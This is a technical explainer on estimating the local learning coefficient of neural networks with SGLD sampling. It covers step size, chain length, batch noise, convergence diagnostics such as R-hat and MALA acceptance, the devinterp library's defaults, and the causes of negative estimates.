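A chain can also leave the neighbourhood of w* without diverging. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) estimated LLCs at several critical points of a small network that represents more features than it has hidden units. At the critical points with higher loss, a badly chosen step size could move the chain to a different state with lower loss. Reducing the step size made this less of a problem but required more steps, and the paper used a separate step size for each group of critical points with similar loss.

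### Chains that are too short

Every chain starts at w*, where the variance is zero, and needs time to spread out. For small εa, the variance after $t$ steps is

$$v_t \approx \frac{1}{a}\left(1 - e^{-\varepsilon a t}\right).$$

With step size $\varepsilon$, the chain's variance along a direction of curvature $a$ reaches 63% of its final value after $1/(\varepsilon a)$ steps and 95% after three times as many, so steep directions settle first. The loss rises throughout this period, so a chain that stops early gives too low an estimate.

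If the chain is much shorter than $1/(\varepsilon a)$ in every direction, neither the loss nor the pull has had time to act. The weights have only diffused, with variance $\varepsilon t$ in each direction, and the loss at step $t$ has risen by $\tfrac12 \varepsilon t\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ on average. Averaging over all $T$ steps and multiplying by nβ gives

$$\hat\lambda \approx \tfrac14\, n\beta\, \varepsilon\, T\, \mathrm{tr}(H).$$

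A very short chain, like very strong localization, returns a multiple of the Hessian's trace, with $2/(\varepsilon T)$ in place of γ. Doubling either the step size $\varepsilon$ or the number of steps $T$ therefore doubles the estimate. Discarding the first 90% of the steps nearly doubles it as well, because the remaining draws come from when the weights have moved farthest.

For example, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2×10⁻⁸, 50,000 steps, γ = 1 and nβ ≈ 72,400 for their largest deep linear networks, which have around 100 million parameters, and kept only the last 10% of the draws. At these settings, a direction with curvature $h$ needs about $690/h$ steps to equilibrate, so directions with curvature below about 0.014 had not equilibrated by the end of the chain. The table shows how much single directions contribute; each should contribute 0.5.

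| Curvature | Steps needed, 1/(εa) | Contribution, all 50,000 draws | Contribution, last 5,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 690 | 0.493 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 6,900 | 0.431 | 0.499 |
| 0.014 | 49,000 | 0.186 | 0.309 |
| 0.001 | 680,000 | 0.018 | 0.033 |

Discarding the early draws corrects the estimate for a curvature of 0.1, but it doesn't help in directions where the chain never equilibrates. This experiment probably had few such directions, because Lau and colleagues drew the network's inputs uniformly between −10 and 10. Those inputs have a mean square of about 33, which makes every curvature 33 times larger than it would be with inputs of unit variance.

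Degenerate directions take longer still, because the weights have farther to spread. At these settings, a chain needs about 345 steps for the loss $w^2$, 63,000 for $w^4$ and 960,000 for $w^8$. A short chain therefore undercounts the flattest directions most, as a strong pull does.

The same calculation casts some doubt on the ResNet experiments of Lau and colleagues, in which LLC estimates fell as the learning rate or momentum increased. If they used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and β = 1/log n, then nβ was about 4,600. With ε = 2×10⁻⁷ and 3,000 steps, the sampler had not equilibrated in directions with curvature below about 0.36. In separate runs with explicit weight penalties, they used ε = 5×10⁻⁸ and 2,000 steps, which raises that threshold to about 2.2. Part of each estimate may therefore reflect the Hessian's trace. Lau and colleagues kept the sampler's settings the same within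 each set of runs to make the estimates comparable, but between sets the short-chain part of the estimate differs by a factor of six for the same network.

### One step size for all curvatures

A chain diverges in directions where $a$ exceeds $4/\varepsilon$ and fails to equilibrate in directions where $a$ is below $1/(\varepsilon T)$. The ratio of these bounds is $4T$, so changing $\varepsilon$ moves the window up or down, but only more steps can widen it. If the user discards the first 90% of the draws and the pull is weak, keeping the error below about 5% at both ends requires the curvatures to lie within a factor of roughly $T/17$ of one another. That factor is about 3,000 for a chain of 50,000 steps and 12 for a chain of 200.

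Real networks may well exceed this range. Wang and colleagues looked for a threshold below which they could treat the Hessian's eigenvalues as zero, but wrote that there is often no clear gap between the near-zero eigenvalues and the rest. Without a gap, some directions are likely to fall just outside any window.

To illustrate the consequences, suppose a network has ten directions of curvature 100, ten of curvature 1 and ten of curvature 0.01, and is flat in all other directions. Its true LLC is 15. The table gives the expected estimate at nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, using the last tenth of the draws.

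| Step size | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10.4 | 15.1 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 13.6 | 16.1 |
| 3×10⁻⁷ | 20.3 | 21.0 |
| 5×10⁻⁷ | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| 6×10⁻⁷ | diverges | diverges |

With a million steps, the estimate levels off near 15 for step sizes between 10⁻⁸ and 3×10⁻⁸, but with 10,000 steps there is no such plateau. A single 10,000-step run at a step size of 1.5×10⁻⁷ would look successful because it gives 15.1, but it gets this value only because the excess contribution from the steep directions offsets the shortfall from the gentle ones.

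### Choosing the step size and chain length

Searching for such a plateau is one way to choose the settings. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) did this for small transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. It tried a grid of values of ε and nβ on a few training runs and checkpoints, and looked for a range of step sizes over which the estimate stayed constant. Some chains diverged. Among the settings with a plateau, it chose the largest nβ, to stay as close as possible to Watanabe's value, and then the largest ε, to keep the chains short.

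The paper's final settings were ε = 5×10⁻⁵, nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, with 4,000 steps per chain, including 2,500 discarded at the start. The chains still hadn't converged at some of the last checkpoints, but the paper used the same settings everywhere to compare checkpoints fairly.

The estimate can plateau across step sizes and still leave out very flat directions. At those settings, a direction needs a curvature of at least about 0.17 to equilibrate within 4,000 steps. A large group of directions with curvatures near 0.0001 would add almost nothing to the estimate at any step size in the sweep.

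Lau and colleagues recommend a different check on the step size, based on the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a classical sampler with the accept-or-reject test that SGLD skips. They compute the probability that MALA would have accepted each SGLD step, but keep every step, and aim for an average probability between 0.9 and 0.95. To save time, they suggest doing this for only about one step in twenty. In their guide, they advise increasing the step size when the average falls below this range, which must be a slip, since smaller steps reduce the numerical error. When the average is above the range, a larger step saves computation.

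They advise lengthening the chain until the loss trace is flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate. Only draws from the flat part should enter the average, and in both the deep linear networks and the ResNets they discarded 90% of every chain. They say extra steps take more time but do not reduce accuracy, which holds only if the pull toward w* is strong enough to keep a long chain near it.

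They also warn that users must retune these settings for each model size, because larger models tend to need smaller steps, and smaller steps require longer chains. The window explains this if the steepest curvature grows with the network, because the step size then has to fall to keep the chain stable, and every gentle direction takes proportionally longer to equilibrate. The table shows the settings they chose for their deep linear networks and the window each setting implies.

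| Parameters | Step size | Steps | nβ | Curvature at which the chain diverges | Lowest curvature that equilibrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 8,700 | 920 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 72,400 | 550 | 0.003 |
| 1 million | 5×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 72,400 | 1,100 | 0.006 |
| 10 and 100 million | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 72,400 | 2,800 | 0.014 |

From the smallest networks to the largest, the step size falls by a factor of 25 while the number of steps rises by a factor of only five. The larger dataset raises nβ, which makes up for the remaining factor of five. Among the networks with 100,000 parameters or more, nβ and the number of steps stay the same, so each cut in the step size leaves more of the gentle directions out of equilibrium.

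Lau and colleagues tuned the step size once for each size class, not for each network, and some chains diverged. They suggest that μ-parameterization may reduce the need for retuning. This method scales a network's weights and learning rates so that good training settings carry over from small models to large ones.

### Why strong localization makes short chains look settled

Increasing γ shortens the time to equilibrium. Since $a$ is never smaller than γ, no direction needs more than about $1/(\varepsilon\gamma)$ steps, which is five steps for Wang and colleagues, who used ε = 0.001 and γ = 200. They ran chains of 200 draws without burn-in, so εγT = 40 and the start-up phase lowers the average by only about 3%. The loss trace rises for a few steps and then looks flat.

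The flat trace shows that the chain has converged to the local posterior, in which the pull suppresses the weakly curved directions. A direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.065 instead of 0.5, and running the chain longer won't change that. At γ = 1 it would contribute 0.48 after equilibrating, which takes about 30 steps. A direction with curvature 0.01 would take about 770 steps, so if the network had many such directions, the loss would still be rising at the end of a 200-step chain. The strong pull prevents this rise by suppressing those directions.

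A stronger pull toward w* (a larger γ) keeps the chain closer to w*. After 200 steps, weights in flat directions have a spread of 0.07 at γ = 200, compared with about 0.4 at γ = 1.

The product εγT, computed from published settings, means little for a preconditioned sampler. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* lists a step size of 10⁻⁶, γ = 200 and 6,000 steps, so εγT = 1.2. With plain SGLD, the pull toward the starting point would only just have taken effect by the end of the chain, but the paper's preconditioned steps may have been much larger than the listed step size.

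### Noise from the batches

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance, from one example to another, of the loss gradient along some direction. The average over a batch of $m$ examples then has an error with variance $\sigma^2/m$. The update multiplies this error by $\varepsilon n\beta/2$, so each step adds variance $\varepsilon^2 (n\beta)^2 \sigma^2/(4m)$ to the injected variance of $\varepsilon$. Relative to the injected noise, the batch noise has size

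$$\kappa = \frac{\varepsilon\,(n\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{4m}.$$

The equilibrium variance rises by a factor of $1 + \kappa$, and so does the direction's contribution to the estimate. Batch noise therefore acts like an increase in temperature that differs between directions.

The size of $\sigma^2$ depends on the data. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model's predictions match the distribution of the data, then $\sigma^2$ equals the curvature $h$, because both are equal to a quantity that statisticians call the Fisher information. With a weak pull, so that $a \approx n\beta h$, this gives

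$$\kappa \approx \frac{\varepsilon a}{4}\cdot\frac{n\beta}{m}.$$

The step size alone causes an inflation of about $\varepsilon a/4$, so the batch noise causes an error $n\beta/m$ times as large. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* used $n\beta = 30$ with batches of 1,024, a ratio of 0.03, so its batch noise was negligible by this measure. At $n\beta \approx 72{,}400$ with batches of 500, the ratio is 145. Matching the error of exact gradients would then require steps about 146 times smaller and a chain 146 times longer. This is a strong argument for the low values of $n\beta$ that people use for transformers. Where $n\beta$ has to be high, the formula suggests using batches at least as large as $n\beta$.

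Lau and colleagues obtained accurate estimates for their deep linear networks at nβ ≈ 72,400 and a batch size of 500, which seems to contradict this, but their data had no label noise. They generated each output by running the true network on the input, so at the true weights every example has a gradient of zero, and $\sigma^2$ is zero there and grows only as the chain moves away. For a linear regression with one weight, Gaussian inputs and noiseless labels, batch sampling multiplies $\varepsilon a/4$ by $1 + 2/m$, a negligible change at $m = 500$.

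The most direct test of batch gradients is Furman and Lau's comparison of SGLD with MALA, which computes exact gradients, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons. They used batches of 32, a step size of 10⁻⁵ and between 100 and 100,000 examples, and the two methods agreed almost exactly at every dataset size. At 100,000 examples κ is about 5.9σ², so a gradient variance σ² of 1 would have made the batch noise about six times as large as the injected noise. The agreement depended on σ² being small, and here too the true network generated the labels without noise. The test shows that batch gradients have little effect on the estimates when the model can fit every example perfectly, but it doesn't show how much they distort estimates on language or natural images, where no model can do so.

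The way the code chooses batches also matters. Lau and colleagues shuffle the dataset once and go through it in fixed batches, instead of drawing a new random batch at each step. If the weights move little during a full pass, the batches' errors nearly cancel, so batch noise has little effect on directions that take many passes to equilibrate. A pass takes 2,000 steps with a million examples in batches of 500, but about 25 steps with CIFAR-10 in batches of 2,048.

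## How can one tell whether the sampling chains worked?

The errors from a bad step size or a short chain depend on the curvatures of the loss, which nobody knows for a real network. Hitchcock and Hoogland conclude that the existing convergence guarantees for SGLD rest on assumptions that neural networks probably violate, so theory doesn't help much either. Users therefore judge chains by their output, by plotting the loss, comparing several chains, computing an acceptance probability and varying the step size. Each check catches some failures, but a chain can pass all of them and still give an estimate far from the true LLC.

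### The loss trace

The simplest check is to plot the loss at each step, with a horizontal line at the starting loss $L_n(w^*)$. In a healthy chain the loss begins at the line, rises as the weights spread out, and levels off. The height of the plateau above the line is the LLC estimate divided by nβ.

| Loss trace | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Rises, then stays level | The chain has settled in the directions it can reach | Check the other diagnostics |
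| Still climbing slowly at the end | The chain is too short | More steps and a longer burn-in |
| Falls below the starting loss and stays there | w* is not a minimum, or the chain has found a better region | See the next section |
| Jumps to a much higher level and stays there | The chain has left the neighbourhood of w* | A smaller step size or a larger γ |
| Isolated spikes | The step size is too large for the steepest directions, or some batches are unusually hard | Compute the loss of the same batches at w* |
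| NaN or infinity | The chain has diverged | A smaller step size |

The plateau is much easier to see at low nβ. Suppose the per-example loss has a standard deviation of 1, so the average over a batch of 500 fluctuates by about 0.045. An LLC of 100 raises the loss by 3.3 at nβ = 30, but by only 0.0014 at nβ ≈ 72,400, about a thirtieth of the batch fluctuation. The trace at high nβ therefore needs heavy smoothing, ideally over whole passes through the data so that every example counts equally. Lau and colleagues could read their traces at that nβ because their deep linear networks fit every example exactly, which leaves almost no variation between batches near w*.

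A trace can also look flat when the estimate misses most of the LLC. For example, a network might have 1,000 steep directions, in which the chain settles quickly, and 10,000 gentle ones, in which settling takes a hundred times as many steps as the chain has. The true LLC is 5,500. If the user keeps only the last tenth of the draws, the steep directions contribute 500 and the gentle ones about 47, so the estimate is 547. During those draws the gentle directions' contribution climbs from 45 to 50, but single-draw values fluctuate by about 22, so the climb is very hard to see.

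If the estimate is still rising, its slope doesn't show how much further it will rise. With ten times as many low-curvature directions, each equilibrating ten times more slowly, the slope would be almost the same but the final estimate would be many times higher.

In their ResNet experiments, Lau and colleagues removed diverging chains and negative estimates by hand. They say these cases were too rare to change the curves and only widened the error bars. Deleting failed chains is riskier when failures are common, because the step size is then close to the stability limit and the surviving chains probably overestimate the contribution of the steepest directions.

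### Agreement between chains

People usually run four to ten chains, which differ in their random noise and often in their batches. According to a reply under *Interpreting Complexity*, bad settings make SGLD's estimates differ significantly between chains, so a wide spread is a clear sign of a problem.

The standard measure of agreement is R-hat, or $\hat R$, also called the Gelman–Rubin statistic. It compares the variance between chain averages with the variance inside each chain. If $W$ is the average variance within a chain, $V$ the variance of the chain averages and $N$ the number of draws per chain, then

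$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{V}{W}} .$$

Suppose four chains of 200 draws have average estimates of 18, 20, 21 and 21. Their variance is $V = 2$. For a true LLC of 20, the gamma distribution from the first section gives $W = 20$, so $\hat R$ is 1.05. If the four averages were 14, 18, 22 and 26 instead, $V$ would be 26.7 and $\hat R$ would be 1.53. The overall average is 20 in both cases, so a user cannot tell them apart from the mean alone.

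$\hat R$ is 1 at convergence, according to *Inspecting posteriors*, a guide to reading sampler output. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* treats values below 1.1 or 1.2 as suitable. Stan, a widely used package for Bayesian sampling, cuts each chain in half before computing $\hat R$, so that a steady trend within a chain shows up as disagreement between its halves.

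The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision as the chain's correlated ones. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between draws $k$ steps apart,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} \rho_k}.$$

If the correlation between draws is 0.9 at one step and falls by the same factor with each further step, 1,500 draws have an ESS of 1,500/19, or about 79. Along a quadratic direction, the ESS of the loss is about $N\varepsilon a/2$, where $N$ is the number of draws and $a$ is nβ times the curvature plus the strength of the pull. With $\varepsilon = 5\times10^{-5}$, nβ = 30 and a negligible pull, 1,500 draws are equivalent to about eleven independent draws in a direction of curvature 10, and about one in a direction of curvature 1.

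A small ESS is less of a problem for the LLC than for many other quantities, because the estimate sums over many directions, whose random errors partly cancel. For an LLC of 100, an ESS of 90 across all chains gives a standard error of about 1. In chains that have settled, $\hat R^2$ is roughly 1 + 1/ESS, with the ESS counted per chain. An $\hat R$ of 1.1 therefore corresponds to only about five independent draws per chain, but eight such chains would still give a standard error of about 1.6 for an LLC of 100.

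Neither $\hat R$ nor the ESS detects an error that all the chains share. $\hat R$ works best when the chains start from widely scattered points, because their agreement then suggests that they no longer depend on where they started. LLC chains all start at w*, so they agree perfectly at step zero and still agree closely when they have barely moved. In the example with 11,000 directions, given about a hundred independent draws per half-chain, $\hat R$ would be about 1.01 even though every chain's estimate is a tenth of the true value. The ESS would also look adequate, because the steep directions dominate the loss and mix quickly.

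Running more chains reduces the random error but not the error that all the chains share. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* ran five chains of 10,000 steps on models with known coefficients, and every finite estimate was too low.

Starting some chains from scattered points would be a stronger test. For a quadratic loss, the local posterior's variance in any direction is at most 1/γ. A chain that starts from w* plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/γ therefore approaches the correct loss from above, while a chain that starts at w* approaches it from below. If their losses meet, both chains have probably settled. The test is practical only when γ is large. At γ = 200 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.07 per weight, but at γ = 1 it is 1, which would ruin most networks' performance and start the chain far from the region it should sample.

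The Geweke diagnostic looks for trends within one chain by taking the difference between the mean of the first 10% of draws after burn-in and the mean of the last 50%, then dividing it by its standard error. Values between −2 and 2 usually indicate an adequate burn-in. Most of the chains in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* had values far outside that range. The paper attributes this to the test's sensitivity to tiny trends when draws cluster tightly, and disregards the extreme values. It instead divides the difference by the overall mean to get a relative percentage difference. This was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22, and the exceptions were the checkpoints whose loss traces looked less converged.

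The percentage is easier to interpret than the Geweke value, but it measures how much the estimate is still moving, not how far it is from its converged value. In the 11,000-direction example it is about 0.6%, which would pass. It also has to be a percentage of the LLC estimate, not of the loss, because if the starting loss is 1 and the average sampled loss is 1.05, a 1% shift in the average sampled loss is a 21% shift in the estimate.

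### Acceptance probability

The step-size check that Lau and colleagues recommend uses the acceptance probability of the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). As the textbook chapter *MCMC* states the general rule, the probability of accepting a move from $x$ to $x'$ is

$$\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\pi(x')\,q(x \mid x')}{\pi(x)\,q(x' \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the density of the target distribution and $q(x' \mid x)$ is the probability density of proposing $x'$ from $x$. For the local posterior and the SGLD update,

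$$\log \pi(x) = -n\beta L_n(x) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert x - w^*\rVert^2, \qquad q(x' \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x' - x - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla\log\pi(x)\rVert^2}{2\varepsilon}\right).$$

A low acceptance probability means the step is too large for the sampler to follow the target distribution accurately. Lau and colleagues aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95.

Besides the backwards advice to increase the step size when the average acceptance probability is too low, their appendix contains other errors that affect anyone who implements its formula. The formula is for a sampler whose noise has variance 2ε, but their SGLD update adds noise of variance ε. On a quadratic loss, this doubles the logarithm of the acceptance ratio, so a true average of 0.95 would be computed as about 0.91. The formula also inverts the density ratio and gives $\log\pi$ the wrong sign. These mistakes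 cancel in the ratio of densities but not in $q$, where the sign error makes the gradient step point uphill. These errors are in the preprint, and the published version may have corrected them.

Version 1 of devinterp, a library developed by the research organisation Timaeus, uses the correct signs and step size and includes the localization term. However, it leaves the first entry of each chain's record at zero and counts it in the average, which lowers the result by about 1% for a chain of 100 draws.

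The same average acceptance can correspond to very different errors in the estimate. On a quadratic loss with exact gradients, the logarithm of the acceptance ratio is the sum over directions of $\tfrac{1}{8}\varepsilon a^2(x^2 - x'^2)$. If one steep direction causes all the rejections, an average of 0.9 means εa is about 1.2, and that direction contributes 0.72 to the estimate instead of 0.5. If 10,000 equally steep directions together cause them, the same average means εa is about 0.05, and the estimate is only 1.3% too high.

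Batch noise causes a bigger problem, because the library's code compares the losses of two successive steps, which come from different batches. With nβ = 30, batches of 1,024 and a standard deviation of 1 between examples, this noise alone keeps the average near 0.72, however small the step size. At nβ ≈ 72,400 with batches of 500, the average falls to about 0.5. In these settings, a user aiming for 0.9 can't reach it by reducing the step size.

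The target of 0.9 to 0.95 therefore makes sense for the deep linear networks that Lau and colleagues used, where noise between batches was small, but not for a language model. Computing both losses and both gradients on one shared batch would remove most of this noise. This requires extra passes, but the added compute is manageable if the user does it for only one step in twenty.

The average acceptance probability also doesn't show whether a chain is too short. With exact gradients, it approaches 1 as the step size goes to zero, even though the weights in a chain of fixed length then barely leave w* and the estimate falls toward zero.

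Lau and colleagues plotted the average acceptance for every deep linear network they sampled. Because they tuned the step size once per size class, the values varied widely, and they link the lowest ones to unstable chains. They write that a suitable step size depends on the local geometry as well as on model size, so a value that works at one set of weights may fail at another.

### The calibration sweep

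A calibration sweep, the plateau search from the previous section, runs the estimator over a grid of ε and nβ to look for a range where the estimate barely depends on ε.

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* chose ε = 5×10⁻⁵ and nβ = 30 this way, with γ = 0.01. Each chain in its sweep had 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws, while the final runs used eight chains of 4,000 steps per checkpoint. At the chosen settings, a direction needs a curvature of about 0.44 to equilibrate in 1,500 steps, so the final runs reached flatter directions that the sweep did not test.

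A plateau in ε shows that the sampler gives stable results for the distribution that γ and nβ define, but not that this distribution gives the right LLC. The network from the previous section, with ten directions at each of the curvatures 100, 1 and 0.01, has a true LLC of 15. The table gives the height of the network's plateau at three pairs of γ and nβ values, and the shortest chain that brings every direction within about 5% of its final value at some step size.

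| nβ | γ | Estimate on the plateau | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | 5.3 | 270 |
| 30 | 1 | 11.0 | 39,000 |
| 72,400 | 1 | 15.0 | 170,000 |

The least accurate settings produce a plateau most easily. A strong pull toward the starting point makes all directions almost equally stiff, so one step size suits them all, but it also suppresses movement in directions of low curvature.

Varying γ as well would expose this. At nβ = 30, reducing γ from 200 to 100 raises the plateau from 5.3 to 6.0, and reducing it to 10 raises it to 8.9. If the estimate keeps rising as γ falls, it still partly reflects the pull toward w*. The transformer paper avoided this problem by using γ = 0.01, at which the pull suppresses only directions with curvature below about 0.0003. But a weight in a flat direction can then drift by about 0.45 over a full chain, which may take it out of the neighbourhood of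 w*.

The effect of changing nβ is harder to interpret. An estimate that stays constant across nβ is good evidence that the volume law holds at those loss levels and that the pull is weak. If the estimate changes, the cause may be the pull, the sampler or a real difference in the shape of the loss at different scales.

The documentation for Timaeus' *devinterp package* describes a tool for such sweeps called `EpsilonBetaAnalyzer`. By default it tries eight values of ε between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and eight values of β, and its plot averages the last 50 steps of each chain. The grid does not vary γ. If the tool spaces the step sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, neighbouring values differ by a factor of 3.7, so the sweep can miss a narrow plateau between two of them. For the network in the table at nβ = 72,400, the chains diverge above a step size of 5.5×10⁻⁷, so they would diverge at every default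 value. Users can set the range themselves, and a sweep in which most chains diverge is easy to recognise as a failure.

### What the libraries report

By default, version 1 of devinterp runs ten chains of 100 draws with no burn-in. According to its documentation, Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package*, the library warns if there are fewer burn-in steps than draws, so the default settings trigger this warning. It also warns if there are more draws than batches in the data loader. With the step size and nβ that the transformer paper chose, a direction of curvature 1 would contribute about 0.036 to the estimate in a default chain, instead of 0.5.

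The documentation lists further diagnostics, but the user must pass a callback for each one, a function that the sampler calls at every draw. These diagnostics include the MALA acceptance rate, the percentage of negative steps, and the sizes of the gradients, the noise and the weights. None of the callbacks computes $\hat R$ or the effective sample size.

If the user doesn't supply the starting loss, which serves as the baseline, the library estimates it by default from as many batches as there are chains. With ten batches of 500 examples and a standard deviation of 1 between examples, the baseline has a standard error of about 0.014. Multiplying this by nβ gives an error in the estimated learning coefficient of 0.4 at nβ = 30 and about 1,000 at nβ ≈ 72,400. All chains share the same baseline, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Lau and colleagues avoid it by computing the starting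 loss on the full dataset.

Version 2.0 of Timaeus' *DevInterp* (2026) replaces the callbacks with a single function, `llc()`. Its example sets nβ = 30, four chains and 200 draws, and prints the average estimate, the estimate for each chain and the loss trace, which includes any burn-in steps. This is a better starting point than a single number, since the user can plot the trace and compute $\hat R$ from it. The example sets neither γ nor a burn-in. The page says that all sampling is sensitive to hyperparameters and links to a guide on choosing them. The page for version 1.2 (van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) listed as a known issue that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science".

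Spider, a separate project that samples with related stochastic-gradient methods, recommends more checks. Its *Sampler Health Checks* covers the effective sample size and split $\hat R$ for each parameter or block of parameters, the effective temperature, and the ratio of batch noise to injected noise. As heuristics, it suggests an effective temperature between 0.8 and 1.2 times the target and a median noise ratio between 0.1 and 1. These ranges are loose for LLC estimation. In a quadratic direction that has equilibrated, a temperature 20% too high inflates that direction's contribution to the estimate by 20%. If Spider's ratio compares variances, as κ did in the previous section, a ratio of 1 doubles the contribution.

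## Why do some estimates come out negative?

An LLC estimate is nβ times the difference between the average sampled loss and the loss at w*, so it is negative whenever the average sampled loss is lower than the loss at w*. The true LLC is never negative. Lowering the loss tolerance can only remove weights from the low-loss region, so the region's volume cannot grow, and the exponent that describes how it shrinks is at least zero.

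An estimate can be negative only if the chain visited weights with lower loss than w*, or if noise in the measured losses outweighed the real gap between the chain's average loss and the loss at w*.

### Starting above the minimum

Let $L_{\min}$ be the lowest loss in the region the chain explores, and let $\Delta L = L(w^*) - L_{\min}$ be the height of the starting weights above it. The estimate then splits into two parts:

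$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L] - L_{\min}\big) - n\beta\,\Delta L \;\approx\; \lambda - n\beta\,\Delta L .$$

The first part is the estimate with the correct baseline, which is about λ if the sampler works. The second part is the error, which for ΔL = 0.001 is −72 at nβ ≈ 72,400 and −0.03 at nβ = 30. If the true LLC is 100, the estimate turns negative once ΔL passes 0.0014 at nβ ≈ 72,400, or 3.3 at nβ = 30. Many language models have a total per-token loss below 3.3.

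A low nβ makes the estimate less sensitive to small training errors, but it also makes those errors harder to detect. A positive estimate at nβ = 30 is almost no evidence that w* is a minimum.

The localization strength γ enters differently, as a single quadratic direction shows. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12 h(x-c)^2$, with w* at $x = 0$ and the minimum a distance $c$ away. Without localization, the local posterior is a Gaussian around the minimum with standard deviation $s = 1/\sqrt{n\beta h}$. The average sampled loss is $1/(2n\beta)$ and the loss at w* is $\tfrac12 hc^2$, so the direction contributes

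$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{c^2}{s^2}\right),$$

which is negative as soon as the starting weights lie more than one posterior standard deviation from the minimum. With the pull switched on, write $p = n\beta h/(n\beta h + \gamma)$ for the loss's share of the direction. The contribution becomes

$$\frac{p}{2}\left(1 - (2-p)\,\frac{c^2}{s^2}\right).$$

If $c > s$, the bracket is negative at every γ, because $p$ is at most 1. The table gives the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 at nβ = 30, where $s$ is 0.18. The correct contribution is 0.5 in every case.

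| γ | c = 0 | c = 0.8s | c = 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.180 | −1.50 |
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.075 | −1.50 |
| 200 | 0.065 | −0.013 | −0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | −0.004 | −0.10 |

In the last column, raising γ moves the estimate from −1.5 to −0.1 because the stronger pull shrinks everything toward zero, so the rise doesn't mean that the problem is nearly solved. In the middle column, the pull even turns a positive contribution negative. This happens because, close to w*, a move downhill lowers the loss in proportion to the distance, while the Gaussian penalty grows with the distance squared. However strong the pull is, a small enough move downhill lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty.

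Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the same effect for a general quadratic loss. Let $g$ be the gradient at the starting weights and $H$ the Hessian. Under a strong pull, his expansion gives

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{\gamma}\left(\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(H) - n\beta\,\lVert g\rVert^2\right).$$

γ sets the size of the estimate, but its sign depends only on the curvatures, the gradient and nβ. If the loss near w* is a pure slope with no curvature, the estimate is exactly $-(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$.

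### Escaping to a separate basin

A stronger pull toward w* does help when w* is a true local minimum but the chain crosses into another basin with lower loss. Lau and colleagues name this crossing as the other source of negative estimates, and it also occurred in the toy-model study of superposition when the step size was badly chosen.

Suppose the other basin lies a distance $D$ away and is lower by ΔL. If the two basins are equally wide, the local posterior favours the one around w* as long as

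$$\gamma > \frac{2\,n\beta\,\Delta L}{D^2}.$$

With nβ ≈ 72,400 and ΔL = 0.001, this requires γ above about 6 if the basins are 5 apart, and above 145 if they are 1 apart. A pull of γ = 145 has little effect on the contribution of a quadratic direction of curvature 1, but it lowers the contribution of a $w^4$ direction from 0.25 to about 0.21. For a basin 0.1 away, γ would have to exceed 14,000, and the pull would dominate most of the directions the estimate is supposed to count.

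So raising γ also helps identify why an estimate is negative. If the estimate jumps to a stable positive value, the chain had probably been escaping. If it stays negative and slowly approaches zero, w* lies on a slope.

### How the starting weights end up too high

Unfinished training is the most common reason. Cai trained five small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits for 100 epochs and ran chains from the checkpoints at nβ = 10,000. With the starting loss as the baseline, as is usual, the average estimate after one epoch was −3,161, because the sampled losses averaged 0.32 below the starting loss of 0.79. The average estimate turned positive between epochs 8 and 9. He also computed the estimate with two other baselines, the lowest loss on the same chain and the lowest loss on a chain started at the end of training.

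| Baseline | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the checkpoint | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Lowest loss on the chain | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Lowest loss on the final chain | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |

The first row rises during training and the other two fall, although all three use the same sampled losses. Since the direction of the trend depends on the number subtracted, the rise in the first row doesn't by itself show that complexity is growing.

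Training can also stall near a saddle, where the gradient is close to zero but the loss still falls in some directions. If the loss along a direction is $-\tfrac12 hx^2$, the direction contributes

$$-\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{\gamma - n\beta h}.$$

When nβ = 30, a direction in which the loss has curvature −1 (h = 1) contributes −0.09 to the estimate for γ = 200 and −15 for γ = 31. For γ below 30, the pull toward the starting point is too weak to hold the chain, and the weights move downhill until the loss curves up again.

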